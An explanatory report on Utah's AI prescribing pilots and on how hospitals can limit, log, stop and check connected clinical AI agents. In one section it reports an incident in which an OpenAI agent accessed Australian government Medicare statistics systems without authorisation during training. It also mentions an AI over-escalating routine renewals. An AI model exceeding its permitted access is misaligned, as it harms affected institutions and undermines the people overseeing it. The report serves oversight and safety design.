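Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many renewals the AI approved and denied, how often physicians agreed, and any complaints. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only if it learns of the harm. A patient who ends up in hospital may never tell Doctronic, so the state would learn more by following a sample of patients itself.

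Patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the two state agencies that signed the agreement. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name. In the agreement, Utah's licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician who is only the named prescriber, relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. This contradicts the AI office's FAQ, which says that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". Disciplining a physician over a case they never saw would be unfair, but the promise means that once physicians stop approving renewals in advance, the name on the prescription gives the patient less protection than it seems to.

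Doctronic's public terms of service were a bigger problem. In them, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. The office now requires companies in these pilots to carry insurance that covers AI errors or to insure themselves.

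Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. If Doctronic breaches its obligations and can't offer an adequate plan to correct the breach, the agreement becomes void. The agreement doesn't specify an error rate or type of harm that would end the pilot.

### The first five months

The service launched in January 2026, and in May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. After a second physician reviewed those cases, at least one physician had approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

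The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and reviewers thought 31% of those escalations were overly cautious.

The first reviewer disagreed with the AI in about 15% of all cases. In 6.5% of cases, the AI would have renewed a drug but the reviewer wanted more information, and in 8.7%, the AI escalated the case when the reviewer thought it could have renewed the drug. Counting the second reviewer, the disagreement rate falls to about 11%.

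More than half of the disagreements were therefore over excess caution, which the AI office called "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Excess caution mostly takes up physicians' time, although it can also harm a patient who runs out of tablets while waiting. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. Second physicians reviewed only cases where the first had objected, so their opinions could raise the AI's score but not lower it. If they had also reviewed the approvals, they would probably have objected to some of them. A fairer test would also give second physicians a random sample of approvals, without telling them what the first physician had decided in any case.

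The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which needs good results before it can renew drugs without prior approval. Even impartial reviewers would have missed some errors, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If that information left out a patient's new kidney disease, the reviewer wouldn't know about it, and the case would count as agreement. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other, but this claim has the same problem.

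#### What has come out since

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

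The state has since started an independent evaluation, but no results seem to be public. Doctronic was still in phase one after about seven months, so physicians had approved every renewal up to then. All the published figures therefore describe decision support and can't show what happens when the AI acts alone. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and the state doesn't seem to have announced whether it extended the pilot.

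### The medical board's demand for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, check for side effects and new interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. Without that review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

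The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. Officials added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the AI was required to carry out the kind of assessment the board wanted. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The consumer group Public Citizen sided with the board in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026).

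The state's answer was good enough for phase one, because suspending the pilot then would have removed a system in which a physician had to approve every renewal. But the board was objecting to refills that no physician reassesses, and those start in phase two. The state could have met that objection by promising not to begin phase two until the board had examined the results. It invited the board to review the data, but the board's role is only advisory.

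The board's concern about outdated treatment is the hardest to answer, because even a correct renewal can postpone a visit at which a doctor would have changed the drug. Checking individual renewals won't reveal such delays. The state would have to compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients elsewhere on how long they go without seeing a clinician and how well their conditions are controlled.

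The two sides have since set up a joint working group, which also reviews new proposals. In its slides, the state asked the board to help evaluate about 40 of them.

### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that Doctronic doesn't have to see a patient's electronic health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but the record may also show falling kidney function, a new pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In its May 2026 memo, the AI office considered three options:

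- **Option A:** the AI may renew a drug only if Doctronic can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these, but patients can decline both and give a reason.
- **Option C:** nothing changes.

The office recommended option B, arguing that ordinary renewals often rely on limited information too. Covering clinicians approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give patients an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. Option A could also shut out people without a regular doctor, about 22% of adults in Utah by one estimate. The office said the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most.

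The comparison with ordinary care is fair, and it suggests that if the board is right about what a refill requires, many human renewals fall short as well. The other two arguments are weaker. People without a regular doctor could still use the service under option A after one free video visit, so far fewer than 22% would be shut out. And the list does include drugs for which the record matters, since the same memo asks for extra checks on some that are still on it. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would need current laboratory results on file, a physician visit at about 90 days and another every six months. Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, would need a recent blood test.

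A better rule would depend on the drug. Doctronic could renew an allergy tablet without the patient's record, but should need the record or a visit before renewing a blood thinner. The memo's proposals for individual drugs come close to this rule and are more useful than its general recommendation.

### Nolla's acne pilot

Nolla's pilot began in October 2026 and runs for a year. Adults send photos of their face and answer questions. The AI then diagnoses acne and chooses from preapproved treatments. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

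In one way this is a bigger step than Doctronic's, because no clinician has diagnosed the patient or chosen the drug. But the AI may prescribe only treatments that go on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and not pills such as isotretinoin. The service excludes anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A wrong cream usually does much less harm than a wrong blood thinner, so it is reasonable to let the AI do more with acne. As with the eye-screening software, a photo can't show every reason for exclusion, so the service depends partly on patients answering questions honestly.

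ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The state's FAQ describes the stages differently, with two independent physicians approving each prescription in the first, weekly reviews in the second and a monthly sample of at least 10% in the third. The binding version is the safety protocol attached to Nolla's contract, so anyone copying the pilot should work from that.

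The FAQ also describes rules that Doctronic's original agreement lacked. For the pilot to advance, the AI and the physicians must agree in at least 95% of cases, and the AI must have missed no "hard stops", meaning rules that should have blocked a prescription. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bans terms of service that limit the company's liability for harm. The state seems to have added this ban because of its trouble with Doctronic's terms.

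#### The 95% agreement test

Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, which would meet the 95% threshold. But 100 cases are too few to test this reliably. An AI with a true agreement rate of 96% would fail about one time in five, and one with a true rate of 90% would pass about one time in 17.

The definition of agreement matters even more. Doctronic's renewals would fail a 95% agreement threshold based on the first reviewer's 91%, but pass based on the combined 97%. If unnecessary escalations also counted as disagreements, the score would be 85%. A regulator that defines agreement after seeing the results will be tempted to choose the definition that produces the result it wants.

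The agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. An AI would score 96% whether its four errors in 100 patients were choosing a slightly too strong cream or giving pregnant patients a drug they shouldn't have. Serious errors therefore need to be counted separately.

### What a run without serious errors can prove

As with the 100 AMIE chats that no physician had to stop, 100 cases without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 100 cases is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a much higher rate is unlikely. Dividing 3 by the number of cases without a serious error gives roughly the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence.

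| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic's phase one) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla's second stage) | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% | 24 |

A phase one with no serious errors can't rule out a serious error rate of one in every 100 renewals, which would be alarming for a blood thinner. The true rate may be far lower.

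These figures also depend on reviewers noticing every serious error. If they notice only 70%, a clean run of 250 is compatible with a true serious-error rate of 1.7%. The figures apply only to similar patients and the same version of the AI. If Doctronic tunes its system to escalate less, the new version will approve cases that the old one sent to physicians, and the earlier results don't measure how well it handles them.

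#### What a 10% sample misses

In the last stage, physicians review only a sample of renewals. If 10,000 renewals contain 10 serious errors, a random 10% sample will include at least one of them about 65% of the time. A 5% sample, which Doctronic's agreement allows, will include at least one about 40% of the time. To be 95% sure of finding at least one, physicians would have to review about 26% of renewals.

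Sampling is also slow to show that an AI has got worse. At 10,000 renewals a year, a 10% sample covers about 83 renewals a month. If a software update raised the serious error rate to 1%, about eight patients would get a seriously wrong renewal in the first month, and the sample would have a 43% chance of including none of them.

Physicians can find more errors with the same effort by concentrating on dangerous drugs. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners and six of the 10 errors are among them. Reviewing all 500, plus 500 of the others chosen at random, would cover about six errors on average, compared with one in a purely random sample of 1,000. The random part is still necessary because it can reveal problems with drugs that everyone thought were safe.

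### Criteria for moving up, moving back and stopping

Utah's pilots have the right general structure, but Doctronic's agreement leaves most thresholds unspecified. The criteria below would fill those gaps. Their numbers are illustrative, and a hospital should set its own before it sees any results.

#### Moving up a stage

The hospital first has to decide what rate of serious errors it can accept for each group of drugs. A good starting point is how often its clinicians' own renewals go seriously wrong. The number of clean cases it needs is then:

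cases needed = 3 / (acceptable error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch)

If it accepts an error rate of 0.5% for a low-risk group and reviewers catch 70% of errors, it needs about 860 cases. For blood thinners, if it accepts only 0.1%, it needs about 4,300.

Physicians can approve the first few hundred of those cases in advance and review the rest afterwards, provided they can correct a mistake before it does lasting harm. A weekly review may be soon enough for an acne cream, but even a day may be too long for a blood thinner. Physicians should therefore keep approving blood thinner renewals in advance until they reach the full number.

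The AI should move up in a drug group only if it also meets these conditions:

1. Physicians who don't work for the vendor have judged a random sample of its decisions, including ones that the first reviewer approved, with the patient's full health record in front of them.
2. Reviewers have caught an agreed share of planted errors, so that a clean run means something.
3. The hospital has followed patients for at least 90 days, the length of the longest renewal, because some harms take that long to appear.
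4. Someone who gains nothing from the AI's expansion has approved the move. In October the state signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test AI tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Organisations like these could do the judging.

#### Moving back

For dangerous drugs, one serious error should be enough to return the whole group to prior approval until someone finds the cause. For low-risk drugs, this rule would bring back prior approval too often. If the AI makes serious errors at an acceptable rate of 0.5%, physicians who sample 100 renewals a month will still find at least one in 39% of months, but two or more in only 9%. For these drugs, physicians should therefore review all of that month's renewals in the group after one error and return the group to prior approval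 after two.

The AI should also return to an earlier stage whenever the vendor changes the model or makes it escalate less, at least for the drugs and patients affected. The same applies if reviewers fall behind, because sampling the AI's decisions protects patients only if someone reviews the sample.

Returning approval to physicians works only if there are enough of them to take over. At three minutes each, 10,000 renewals a year would take less than an hour and a half of physician time a day, but 1,000 renewals a day would take 50 hours. The hospital should therefore limit the service to the number of renewals its physicians could approve at short notice. Otherwise, it will be reluctant to take authority back from the AI when it needs to.

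#### Stopping

A hospital should end the service, and not just add more checks, in any of these situations:

- The same kind of serious error happens again after the vendor says it has fixed the cause.
- The vendor hides an error or repeatedly reports harm late.
- A full review shows that the AI makes more serious errors than the clinicians it replaced, and retraining or narrower limits don't help.
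- The trial period ends without evidence that patients got their medicines sooner, took them more reliably or benefited in some other way.

Utah should take the last of these seriously. The case for Doctronic rests largely on an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. But many people miss doses because they can't afford the drugs, forget to take them or don't want them, and faster renewals won't help with that. Pharmacy records could show whether Doctronic's patients have fewer gaps in their supply than similar patients who renew the usual way.

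Patients will still need their medicines on the day the AI stops. Before launch, the hospital should arrange for clinicians to take over pending requests, starting with patients who will run out first and those on drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly.

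## Deciding permitted actions when AI systems are connected

Each of Utah's agreements sets limits for one AI service. In a hospital, one AI's output can become another's input, and limits on each system don't necessarily limit what they do together. For example, if an agent may change a patient's status in the health record, and another system creates drug orders whenever a certain status appears, the agent can in effect order drugs. Treatment could then start without anyone having decided on it, even though each system might rank low on the scale of autonomy. The hospital therefore has to control what the connected systems can cause together, as well as what each may do by itself.

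### From a risk score to a drug order

Suppose a 71-year-old woman on a surgical ward develops a fever overnight, and four AI systems handle her case in turn.

1. **Risk score.** The software reads her record and rates her risk of sepsis as high. Her nurse can examine her and disagree, but only if the software shows the nurse the score as well as passing it on.

2. **Triage agent.** The agent writes a summary for the other systems and sets her status to "suspected sepsis". Its copy of her record is three hours old and lacks a new blood test showing that her kidneys are failing. The physician on duty could question the status or notice the missing test, but only if the agent alerts them.

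3. **Ordering agent.** The new status prompts this agent to draft an order for a full dose of gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. A physician has to sign the draft, so this is the best opportunity to disagree. If the agent could place orders itself, that opportunity would disappear.

4. **Pharmacy check.** The software compares the dose with the kidney function in the triage agent's summary and finds no problem. A pharmacist can still hold the drug, but sees only that the order passed.

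The nurse who gives the drug can refuse, but by then four systems seem to support giving it. The ordering agent and the pharmacy check both relied on the same outdated summary, so the check added almost no protection against this error. The check would have caught the error if it had taken the kidney result directly from the laboratory system.

Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, warn that a single misread laboratory value can silently lead to a wrong diagnosis and then a harmful recommendation. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), part of a handbook for academic medical centres, explains that later agents often don't catch such errors because their designers built them to treat what they receive as authoritative. The problem could affect many systems, since *Agentic artificial intelligence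 in radiology workflow* reports that 45% of clinical multi-agent studies used chains in which each agent hands its output to the next.

### How errors add up

Suppose the hospital adds a fifth system to schedule the dose, and each of the five is right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.98^5, or about 90%. Among 1,000 patients, about 96 would have an error somewhere in the chain. For the whole chain to be right 98% of the time, each system would have to be right about 99.6% of the time.

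Real errors won't be exactly independent. The chain would be right for 90% of patients if no two systems ever made a mistake on the same patient, and for 98% if all five always made mistakes on the same patients.

A later step can also catch an earlier mistake. After four steps that are each right 98% of the time, about 78 of 1,000 patients have an error. A final check that catches 70% of these would leave about 23. But if half of the errors came from a summary that the check also relied on, and the check missed all of those, about 50 would remain.

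Even these calculations assume that a system performs as well in the chain as it does alone, which may not be true. Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, used 2,400 real cases of four abdominal diseases, including appendicitis. They tested eight language models on half the cases and picked the best for each of three jobs: choosing tests, interpreting laboratory results and making the diagnosis. They then tested the combination on most of the other half.

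The combination of top models was right in 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for one of the best systems the team had assembled without choosing the top model for each job. The combination's diagnosing model had scored 78% when it did all three jobs itself. One possible reason for the drop is that the team chose the test-ordering model partly because it ordered few tests, which may have left the diagnosing model short of information.

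The models are now old, but a hospital that buys the best risk score, triage agent and pharmacy check separately could have the same problem, so it should run its silent trial on the whole chain and compare the final draft order with what the patient needed. It should also repeat the trial when it moves the chain to a new setting. Safavi-Naini's team argues that success in one clinical setting is very little evidence of success in another.

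### Why two agents may amount to one opinion

A hospital might have a second agent check the first for errors. This helps less if both agents make the same mistakes. Suppose each agent answers a yes-or-no question about the same 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. The table compares independent errors with what might happen if both agents used the same model and shared 80 of their errors.

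| | Independent errors | 80 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Only one right | 180 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

If the two agents' errors are independent, only about one agreed answer in 80 is wrong, so agreement is strong evidence that the answer is right. With the shared errors, one in 12 is wrong, hardly better than the one in ten for a single agent. The agents also disagree far less often, so the second agent may seem reassuring when it is mostly repeating the first one's mistakes.

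An experiment in *ClinicalAgents* (2026) suggests that repeated runs of one model share many errors. Taking a majority vote over seven GPT-5.2 runs per case instead of three raised the average score by only 0.001 and cost 2.4 times as much. A system that gave agents different jobs and had them revise their conclusions based on the evidence scored about 0.05 higher than the seven-run vote. Agents built on one model can therefore still be useful to each other, but their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

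Using models from two companies should help, but they may still make the same errors because they probably learned from much of the same text. A silent trial can measure how often this happens.

### What the Mount Sinai study tested

Dividing work among agents can still improve accuracy. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handling a batch of tasks. In one, a single agent received the whole batch. In the other, a coordinating program called an orchestrator gave each task to a separate agent with one tool. The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting facts from discharge notes and calculating drug doses.

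With five tasks, the coordinated agents were right 90.6% of the time and the single agent 73.1%. With 80 tasks, those figures fell to 65.3% and 16.6%. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, scored 91.4% with 80 tasks when coordinated and 33.9% when a single agent did them all.

Much of this gap probably comes from giving one agent 80 unrelated tasks at once. A hospital could avoid that without elaborate coordination by giving the agent one task at a time. Across the four models, the coordinated agents still got about 28 of every 80 tasks wrong, which is far too many for a system that calculates doses unsupervised. Newer models would presumably do better.

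The study didn't use live patient records, test clinical decisions or include review by clinicians. Each agent worked on its own task, so the results can't show what happens when one agent's mistake becomes another's input. According to Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care*, the team plans to test the approach in clinical settings with real-time patient data.

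Other results suggest that coordination helps mainly when a single agent does badly. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents outside medicine, coordination raised accuracy in 17 of the 18 comparisons in which the single agent scored 45% or less, and lowered it in 13 of the 17 in which the single agent scored higher. In medicine, *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites a benchmark in which general clinical agents improved accuracy by 0.5–8.9%, which was not statistically significant, while using 10 to 100 times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. A hospital should therefore try a single agent first and add others only if doing so improves results on its own cases.

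### Separate rights to read, draft and carry out

The most useful control is to treat reading information, drafting an action and carrying it out as separate rights, and to give each agent only the rights its task requires. Security specialists call this principle least privilege. The ordering agent in the gentamicin case needs to read test results and draft orders, but not to place them.

The SMART on FHIR standard lets a hospital restrict an agent to certain types of data, for certain patients, during certain sessions. Many vendors ask for much broader access because it makes their products easier to install, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* advises hospitals to negotiate narrower access before they buy.

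The hospital should then set limits for each kind of action, based on what the action can trigger elsewhere. If changing a patient's status triggers a drug order, permission to change the status needs the same safeguards as permission to order the drug. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If one agent can read patients' diagnoses and pass them to another that sends messages, the two can disclose a diagnosis to the wrong person.

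#### Names and logs

Each agent needs its own identity in the record software. If the triage agent used the duty physician's login, the record would show that the physician had suspected sepsis. The log should show which agent looked at which patient's data, when, and what action followed. In the gentamicin case, it should also show how old the triage agent's data was, so an investigator could trace the wrong dose back to the missing blood test.

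#### A stop that reaches every system

Turning off the triage agent wouldn't remove the gentamicin order it had already caused. A proper stop has to block new actions in every linked system and hold unsigned drafts. It should also list the patients whose care relied on the faulty output, so that clinicians can review them. It shouldn't automatically cancel treatment a clinician has approved, because stopping treatment suddenly may be more dangerous than continuing it.

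The hospital has to decide in advance what triggers an automatic stop, who may stop and restart the systems, and how staff will work while they are stopped. It also needs to rehearse the stop and the backup plan. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that a rehearsal may show that the stop doesn't reach every component, or that the backup plan depends on someone who doesn't work nights or weekends.

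#### Being able to act and being permitted to

An incident in Australia showed that telling an agent what it may do is not enough. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. One agent got into systems behind a public portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

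ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the portal held aggregate data and that the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said of the agent's action, "It wasn't asked to." The government learned of the breach only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister later said the breach's direct implications were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

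The agent could access the data, but nobody had permitted it to. Australia's security agencies didn't detect the breach before OpenAI reported it. A hospital should also assume that an agent may try something outside its instructions. The record software itself has to block such actions, and someone has to watch the logs for attempts.

### Requiring evidence before an action

Restricting an agent's rights doesn't ensure that it has the facts straight. In the gentamicin case, every system stayed within its permissions. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a control for this problem. The agent may reason and plan as it likes, but it can't carry out a high-risk action until independent sources have confirmed the relevant facts. The proposal's medical example is an AI agent that wants to prescribe a controlled drug:

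1. The agent tells a central program, the hub, what it wants to do. The hub gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs.

2. The agent collects that evidence from three services: the patient's health record, a drug-interaction checker and a service that confirms registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which US prescribers need for controlled drugs. Each service adds a digital signature that covers its answer, the request number and an expiry time. The agent therefore can't alter an answer or reuse it for another prescription.

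3. The hub checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, then applies fixed rules. The drug-interaction check must be clear, the DEA registration valid and the patient at least 18. If the drug is controlled, the registration must cover its class. If the patient has transferred from elsewhere, the system must already have released their medical records through the same process.

4. If the request passes, the hub issues the prescription or gives the agent permission for that one action. Otherwise it refuses. Either way, it adds the decision to a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

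The hub could have prevented the gentamicin error by requiring a current kidney test result signed by the laboratory system. It would then have ignored the triage agent's outdated summary.

#### Weaknesses of the proposal

The example also shows that a hub can correctly enforce inadequate rules. Its rules don't cover the dose, the patient's kidney function or whether the patient needs the drug, so the gentamicin order could pass. They would also exclude every patient under 18 and require a valid DEA registration for all drugs, though US law requires one only for controlled drugs. Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that the model can't guarantee good rules and leaves the organisation that uses it responsible for them.

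A bigger problem is that no clinician has to approve the prescription. This agent could start a patient on a controlled drug, while Utah doesn't let Doctronic's AI even renew a prescription for one. A hospital could fix this by adding a clinician's signed approval to the required evidence.

Salfeld-Nebgen describes several other weaknesses:

- A signature proves which service gave an answer, not that the answer is true. If the laboratory mixes up two patients' samples, the hub will accept the wrong result.
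- Facts can change between the check and the action. Short expiry times reduce this risk but don't remove it.
- The hub controls only the actions that someone has classed as high-risk. In the gentamicin case, a hospital could easily have left out the change of status.
- An agent can reach a harmful result through a series of steps that are each allowed, which is the main danger with connected systems. The hub can require proof that an earlier step went through the same process, but not that the steps make sense together.
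- Collecting the evidence takes time and engineering work, which may be too much for routine actions.

The software is a proof of concept, and nobody seems to have published a test of it in a hospital. Hospitals can still use the central idea without building the whole system. Before a risky action, the final check should get the important facts from their original source, not from the agent requesting the action.

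### What hospitals allow now

Hospitals that have described their rules mostly let agents do administrative work and leave clinical orders to humans. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026) that UCHealth in Colorado uses agents for documentation, scheduling, billing and patient flow. The agents have no access to ordering. AI at UCHealth can recommend a treatment and prepare the order, but a clinician must accept it. UCHealth also keeps full logs and can stop the agents immediately.

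Richard Zane, UCHealth's chief medical and innovation officer, said that this limit is set by regulation, liability and culture, "not by what the models can already do". A rule that bars AI from placing orders works only if it also covers indirect routes, such as the AI setting a status that makes another system create an order.

Yale New Haven Health in Connecticut requires a human in the loop for all clinical decision and diagnostic tools. It lets administrative agents act alone, with periodic audits, once they have passed extensive human checks. Hoag, a California system with two hospitals, had not deployed any agents by April 2026. Its chief digital officer said she would doubt any health system that claimed to have fully deployed them, because the tools to oversee them responsibly didn't broadly exist yet.

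Administrative work isn't always low-risk. Some agents already send treatment requests to insurers, whose own AI may review them. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* points out that a mistake in such a request reaches another organisation before anyone at the hospital has seen it. Even so, its suggested rules make human review optional for low-risk requests, while requiring a clinician's approval for every order and every change to a patient's medication or problem list.

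#### Advice from the Coalition for Health AI

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) brings together health systems and AI companies. Its July guide to agents says an identified person should approve an agent's output before it enters the health record, and the record should show what the agent added or changed (CHAI, 2026). In the gentamicin case, this would have required someone to confirm the "suspected sepsis" status before the ordering agent could react to it.

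CHAI also wants patient data passed between agents to include information about the patient's consent. If a patient agreed to share data for treatment only, an analytics agent that later receives the data must decline to use it. The common protocols for connecting agents don't do this by themselves, because they weren't designed for healthcare.

CHAI suggests that hospitals decide what to measure by asking clinicians how they would supervise a member of staff doing the same task. Hospitals should also measure mistakes that a person almost certainly wouldn't make, such as silently carrying on when the agent should have stopped and asked for help. CHAI's accompanying test framework, *Agentic AI*, recommends having experts judge the steps in an agent's plan instead of comparing them with a single correct sequence, because an agent may take different steps each time.

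The guide warns that many tasks don't need an agent and are better done with fixed, validated software. This advice is notable because it comes from a group that includes companies selling agents. The guide also reports that one health system found about three times as many agents built in its approved tools as projects that had passed formal review. A permission table is little use for agents that nobody has listed, so a hospital should start with an inventory of its agents.

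### A sample permission table

The table gives possible starting rules for the systems in the gentamicin case. The time limits are illustrative.

| Action | What the agent may do | Who approves each case | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a patient's record | Carry it out | Nobody | Only patients assigned to it, and only the data it needs |
| Send a case to a clinician's queue | Carry it out | Nobody | May raise a case's priority but not lower it |
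| Set the status to "suspected sepsis" | Draft it | The patient's nurse or physician | The screen shows what the change will set off |
| Order a drug | Draft it | A prescriber, then a pharmacist | The dose check uses current results direct from the laboratory, and an unsigned draft expires after an hour |
| Pause a dose that looks unsafe | Carry it out for up to 15 minutes | Nobody, but a nurse or pharmacist can end the pause | The agent alerts both at once, can't cancel the drug and can't pause drugs for which delay is dangerous |

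The status change needs approval mainly because it triggers a drug order. If the hospital removed that link, an agent could probably set the status alone, as long as staff knew that an AI had set it.

Letting an AI system pause a dose departs from CHAI's advice, because the pause would enter the record before anyone approved it. But a short delay that a nurse can end immediately is usually safer than giving a drug that a check has just flagged.

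### When two AI systems disagree

Suppose the pharmacy check does read the laboratory system directly and rejects the gentamicin dose that the ordering agent has drafted. The hospital needs a rule for what happens next:

1. Neither system may carry out the disputed action. Treatment that a clinician has already approved continues. If the systems disagree about urgency, the case goes to a clinician on the more urgent timescale.

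2. The software checks whether both systems used the same current data. If not, it fetches the data from the original source and runs each system once more, without showing either one the other's answer.

3. If they still disagree, a named clinician decides, after seeing both answers and the data behind them. The time limit depends on the action. For suspected sepsis it should be a few minutes, because the patient may still need an antibiotic, even if it isn't this one.

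4. The hospital records the dispute and later checks which system was right.

If the two systems agree after the rerun, the resulting draft still needs whatever approval the permission table requires. The software shouldn't settle disputes by majority vote unless the hospital has measured how often the systems make the same mistakes. It also shouldn't have the agents argue until they agree, because language models sometimes give up correct answers when given plausible but false arguments.

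A hospital could let one system's answer automatically override another's if nearly all past disputes of the same kind were settled in the first system's favor and a mistake would do little harm. For example, a tested dose calculator's arithmetic should usually override a language model's, but the calculator can't determine whether the patient needs the drug.
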